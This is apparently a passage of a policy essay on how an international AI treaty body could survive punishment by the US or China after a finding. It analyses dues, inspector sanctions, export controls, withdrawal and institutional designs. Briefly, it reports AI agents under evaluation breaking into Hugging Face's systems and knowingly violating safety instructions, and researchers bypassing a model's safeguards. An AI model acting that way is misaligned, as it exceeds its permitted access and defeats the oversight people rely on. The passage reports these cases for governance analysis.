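Rules that let open cases continue after a state leaves deter a narrower kind of exit, because they remove the advantage of leaving just before a finding, as Nicaragua's case and Duterte's arrest showed. An AI body's inspectors would also need to keep the evidence they had gathered, because a state that had left would be unlikely to let them back in for more.

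The strongest deterrent is a treaty that members must accept or leave as a whole. In 1999 Peru tried to reject the jurisdiction of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights while staying in the underlying human rights treaty. The court refused, and Peru did not leave the treaty. The rule doesn't keep every member in, since Trinidad and Tobago had left the whole treaty a year earlier because of delays in death-row cases. Helfer and Slaughter expected the rule to work best where the treaty as a whole is valuable to members, as at the WTO.

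The prediction that the United States would not readily leave the WTO was right. It has stayed a member and kept blocking the appointment of appeals judges, and it loses far less by doing so than it would by giving up the trade rules. A treaty that gives members a lot to lose by leaving must therefore also stop a dissatisfied member from disabling the body from inside.

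## How would an AI body withstand punishment after a finding against a leading AI power?

As of December 2026, no international body can rule that a state has broken an agreement to limit advanced AI, because governments have not made such an agreement. They do have a UN panel of scientists, a loose network of national testing institutes and a new dialogue between the United States and China.

### What governments have built so far

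The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, with 40 experts who assess evidence for governments. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) described the panel's first report, released in July 2026, as a shared evidence base for UN members.

That September the panel examined a particular failure for the first time. AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic security practices. The panel worried more that current training methods can produce agents that knowingly violate safety instructions. The panel had no rule to apply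 and accused no government, so this doesn't show how Washington would treat a formal finding.

Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before companies release them, and ten other countries, including France and Japan, have similar institutes. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the British institute can't compel a company to share a model and relies on goodwill. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without submitting it, the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the institute would not get to test new models from either company.

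*UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) cites press reports that in October the White House reversed a decision to block British officials from testing advanced American models. If those reports are right, the companies were not entirely free to decide whether to give British officials access, and a close American ally lost access for a time even though it had not ruled against anyone.

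The EU's AI Office has a stronger legal position because European law lets it demand access to models. But *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, describes companies as reluctant to give the office access because it is a regulator. The office enforces European rules on companies and has no mandate to judge states.

The United States and China came closest to direct talks on the subject in September 2026, when their presidents met in Washington. They announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after President Trump's preferred term for AI and due to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments as saying its purpose is to "exchange views on risks and benefits". They also promised a channel for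 reporting serious incidents, which they were still developing in mid-November, according to *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (EconoTimes). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

### What the draft treaties leave out

Researchers have been drafting possible agreements for several years. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. A much fuller text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than people until that is safe.

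*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban on training any model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations. Smaller runs above 10²² would need approval. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. A technical body under the Council would track chips and check training runs. The Council would appoint that body's director-general for four years and could recall them.

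The consensus rule would prevent one power from dismissing the director-general alone, which the United States in effect tried to do at the OPCW's council in 2002. But the rule would also let one power weaken the director-general's independence by blocking a second term, a successor or the annual budget.

The same rule largely determines what happens to findings. An inspection of a suspected secret site needs the consent of both powers, and the inspected state must approve the inspectors. The Council then decides whether anyone broke the agreement. The article on disputes does not require an accused member to recuse itself, so either power could veto a finding against itself. The draft therefore avoids retaliation by the United States or China mainly by letting either country block findings against it.

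Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement on the grounds that it reflects where power lies. They also expect each power to rely on its own intelligence services, and the technical body would have to give both powers everything it learned. If China discovered from that information that an American company had cheated, it could respond without waiting for a ruling. That may be enough for China, but Brazil or Kenya would have no finding to rely on.

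The draft offers less protection for money and staff. Only Council members pay dues, so if the two powers split the cost equally and one refused to pay, the body would lose half its budget. The articles on governance, inspections and disputes contain no reserve fund, no penalty for arrears and no immunities for inspectors. The draft protects whistleblowers far more, for example by forbidding governments to punish them by cancelling their visas or blacklisting them. An inspector could perhaps claim the same protection, but the clause is plainly meant for insiders who expose secret projects.

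One clause might help a finding survive by letting the director-general publish detailed test results if that seems necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. Either power can veto the technical body's decisions, but a veto can't make published results secret again.

Under the draft, a state that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips. Other members may use sabotage or military force as a last resort against dangerous AI projects, including those of former members. That threat is hard to believe if the departing state has nuclear weapons. Some of these gaps are probably deliberate, since Scher and colleagues call the text an illustration and leave many details to later negotiation. But negotiators are unlikely to fill them unless someone asks them to.

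### Why an AI body would depend on the states it judged

An AI body would need American and Chinese models to test, because most of the leading AI companies are in those two countries. It would probably also need their chips and cloud services to run the tests. And it would have to recruit from a very small group of experts. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and cite an Amazon research head who said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget.

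Most people who could become inspectors work for American or Chinese companies, and would probably hope to return to them afterwards. American sanctions would stop any American company from employing them without a licence, which would hurt them more than it hurts a judge near retirement.

Inspectors would also have to visit data centres in person. In principle, secure features built into chips could report remotely what the chips are doing, but Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that these would take two to five years to develop, and they know of little progress so far. Until these features exist, a government could stop most of the work by refusing visas.

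The United States showed in June 2026 how quickly access to AI models can disappear. On 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order barring all foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic said it could not separate foreigners from Americans at such short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

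The government reportedly acted because researchers had bypassed the safeguards and gained access to the models' full ability to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the demonstration the company reviewed found only a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive*, the government published neither the order nor its reasons, so outsiders couldn't tell which side was right.

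The Commerce Department also did not need other agencies to agree. The head of its export-control bureau told Congress that there had been no interagency review and that the law required none, S&P Global (2026) reported. The department exempted some trusted partners from the Mythos ban on 26 June and lifted all the restrictions about three weeks after imposing them, DW reported.

The order did not involve an international body, but a similar letter could lock out an AI body's foreign inspectors overnight while its American ones kept their access. The order's wording made no exception for allied governments, even though Britain's institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch.

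The order also rests on a new legal theory. Commerce treated use of a model over the internet as an export, although it had taken the opposite view of remote access to software in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014. A customer with employees in Canada sued. A founding treaty could remove the uncertainty by requiring every member to write a permanent export licence for the body into national law. An American president who wanted to cut off the inspectors would then have to either persuade Congress to change that law or break it.

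China could, in much the same way, cut off a body that relied on Chinese cloud companies. Withdrawing Chinese models would be harder, because companies such as Alibaba publish many of them for anyone to download, and no government can recall a file that the body has already copied. Alibaba's Qwen is the most downloaded model family on Hugging Face, according to RUSI.

### A finding and the eighteen months after it

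Suppose an AI body has an annual budget of $100 million and a reserve of $10 million. The United States and China each pay 25% of the budget, and the other members pay the rest. The treaty forbids training runs above 10²⁴ operations. In December the inspectors conclude that a company in one of the two countries used 10²⁵ operations in a training run, ten times the limit. That country's government denies this and sets out to punish the body.

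The finding is safest if it takes effect without a vote, since the accused country would block any decision that needed consensus. Inspectors should also move their evidence abroad before they announce anything. The MIRI draft would make this difficult because it forbids inspectors to take data out of a training facility. But it lets the technical body ask for copies of the model from different points in its training, and the director should store those in several countries.

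The government withholds its dues in January. If spending cuts and extra money from other members each cover 5% of the budget, the reserve lasts 8 months. The other power might also stop paying, perhaps because it won't fund limits that its rival ignores. If both stop in January and the cuts and extra money stay the same, the gap is $40 million a year and the reserve lasts 3 months.

A deposit of two years' dues ($50 million) from each power would protect the body better than a reserve in this situation, because the body could draw on more money as more states defaulted.

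In March the government targets the inspectors. The United States could freeze their accounts. China might refuse them entry, or pressure any who are Chinese citizens. In 2018 China detained Meng Hongwei, the Chinese president of the police organisation Interpol, during a trip home, and a court later jailed him for bribery. There is no sign that China was punishing Interpol, but his international post did not protect him from his own government.

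Paying salaries early and using a public bank would keep most of the staff paid. The treaty could also protect them better than the Rome Statute protects the International Criminal Court's judges, because the accused state would be a member. It could require all members to write an exemption from sanctions for the body's staff into national law. American judges could enforce that exemption against a president, at least until Congress repealed it. Chinese courts would be much less likely to defy the Communist Party's leaders, so inspectors with family in China would remain exposed.

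In May the body's cloud provider closes its account. Inspectors need computing power to rerun parts of a company's training and check that its records are accurate, so the body now needs its own chips. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. At that rate, repeating the whole disputed training run within a month would take about 3,900 chips and cost about $120 million, more than the body's annual budget. Repeating a random 1% of the run in the same time would take 39 chips and cost about $1.2 million. This sample could miss a short stretch of false records, but it would probably expose a company that had falsified most of them.

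Chips in the body's own building keep working after a supplier cuts it off, unless someone can disable them remotely. The MIRI draft lists a remote shutdown switch, controlled by the Council, as one possible tool for checking compliance. The body should keep its own machines out of any such system, and could use them to run downloaded models for routine work such as reading training code.

Owning chips would not help the body with its next investigation, though. If the government bars inspectors from its data centres and tells companies to stop sharing models, the body can still defend its December finding but can't tell whether the company has broken the limit again. None of the usual protections solves this. Other members could penalise the refusal, for example by agreeing in advance not to buy AI services from a country that shuts inspectors out, but they would have to be willing to give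 up some of the best models in the world.

In July the government gives 12 months' notice that it will leave. If the treaty lets open cases continue after an exit, the finding stands and the body can keep examining the evidence it already has, but it would probably get no new inspections.

By the time the exit takes effect, the state will have paid nothing for 18 months. Without deposits, the body would have needed a reserve of $22.5 million to last that long, or $60 million if both powers had stopped paying. The remaining members can then divide the missing share, which raises their dues by a third. If both powers leave, the remaining members' dues double, and those members would be paying for a body with no access to most of the companies it was created to inspect.

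### Three ways to build the body

The scenario assumed a standing agency with its own staff and budget, like the OPCW. Governments could instead leave inspections to a commission of the two leading powers, with each power's officials inspecting the other's sites. They could also have technical experts determine what happened and let governments decide whether it broke the agreement. The MIRI draft combines a two-power council with a technical body.

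| Punishment | Standing agency | Two-power commission | Separate fact-finders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld dues | Needs deposits or a large reserve | Little to withhold, since each power pays its own inspectors | Needs the same protections for a smaller budget |
| Sanctions on staff | Permanent staff are exposed | The rival can sanction officials in return | Experts are exposed, but governments give the verdict |
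| Loss of access | Keeps old evidence but can't gather more | The rival can close its own sites in return | Keeps old evidence but can't gather more |
| Exit | Other members can carry on | The commission ends | Other members can keep the experts at work |

A standing agency gives a hostile government the most to attack, and the great powers may refuse to create one that could rule against them. Nuclear inspections offer some evidence of this. The International Atomic Energy Agency can inspect all declared nuclear material in most countries, but the five recognised nuclear powers choose which of their civilian sites to open. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons did inspect American and Russian chemical weapons, but both countries had already promised to destroy them, so the inspectors were mostly confirming what the owners wanted to prove. An AI agency would similarly need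 the United States and China each to want proof about the other more than they feared an adverse finding. Its advantage is that its staff could keep evidence and expertise through several changes of government.

A two-power commission has almost nothing to punish, but it can't settle a dispute if either side objects. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, under which the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other, ended over such a dispute. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile. Russia denied it and made accusations of its own. The treaty's inspections had ended years earlier, and no neutral body could decide who was right. The United States withdrew in 2019.

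The same treaty also provides the best argument for a commission. By 1991 the two sides had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under each other's supervision. Each had good reason to admit the other's inspectors, because if it refused, the other side could have refused in return. An agency can't threaten to retaliate in kind, so a commission may well get better access as long as both powers want the agreement to last. Other countries would have to rely on the two governments' accounts of what their inspectors found.

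Fact-finding kept separate from assigning blame has already survived one great-power veto. In 2014 the OPCW created a mission that could establish whether anyone had used chemical weapons in Syria, but not who. Russia used its veto in 2017 to end the joint investigation into who was responsible, but the fact-finding mission carried on.

A numerical limit, however, makes it much harder to separate the experts' reporting from the governments' judgment. If an expert reports that a named data centre performed 10²⁵ operations and the limit is 10²⁴, governments have almost nothing left to judge. The accused power would know whom to punish, as it would with an agency's inspectors. This objection is largely right, and the experts would need the same protection as inspectors for their pay, evidence and immunity.

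Separating measurement from the political verdict still helps, because a government can block the verdict without erasing the measurement, and other governments can return to that measurement years later. The separation may also help the experts keep the trust of both sides. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, argues that scientific panels lose authority if they lack either political legitimacy or scientific freedom. A great power can more easily accept experts who only measure than experts who also condemn. The United States and China already plan to exchange methods for testing advanced models, and agreeing on how to count the operations in a training run would be a modest next step.
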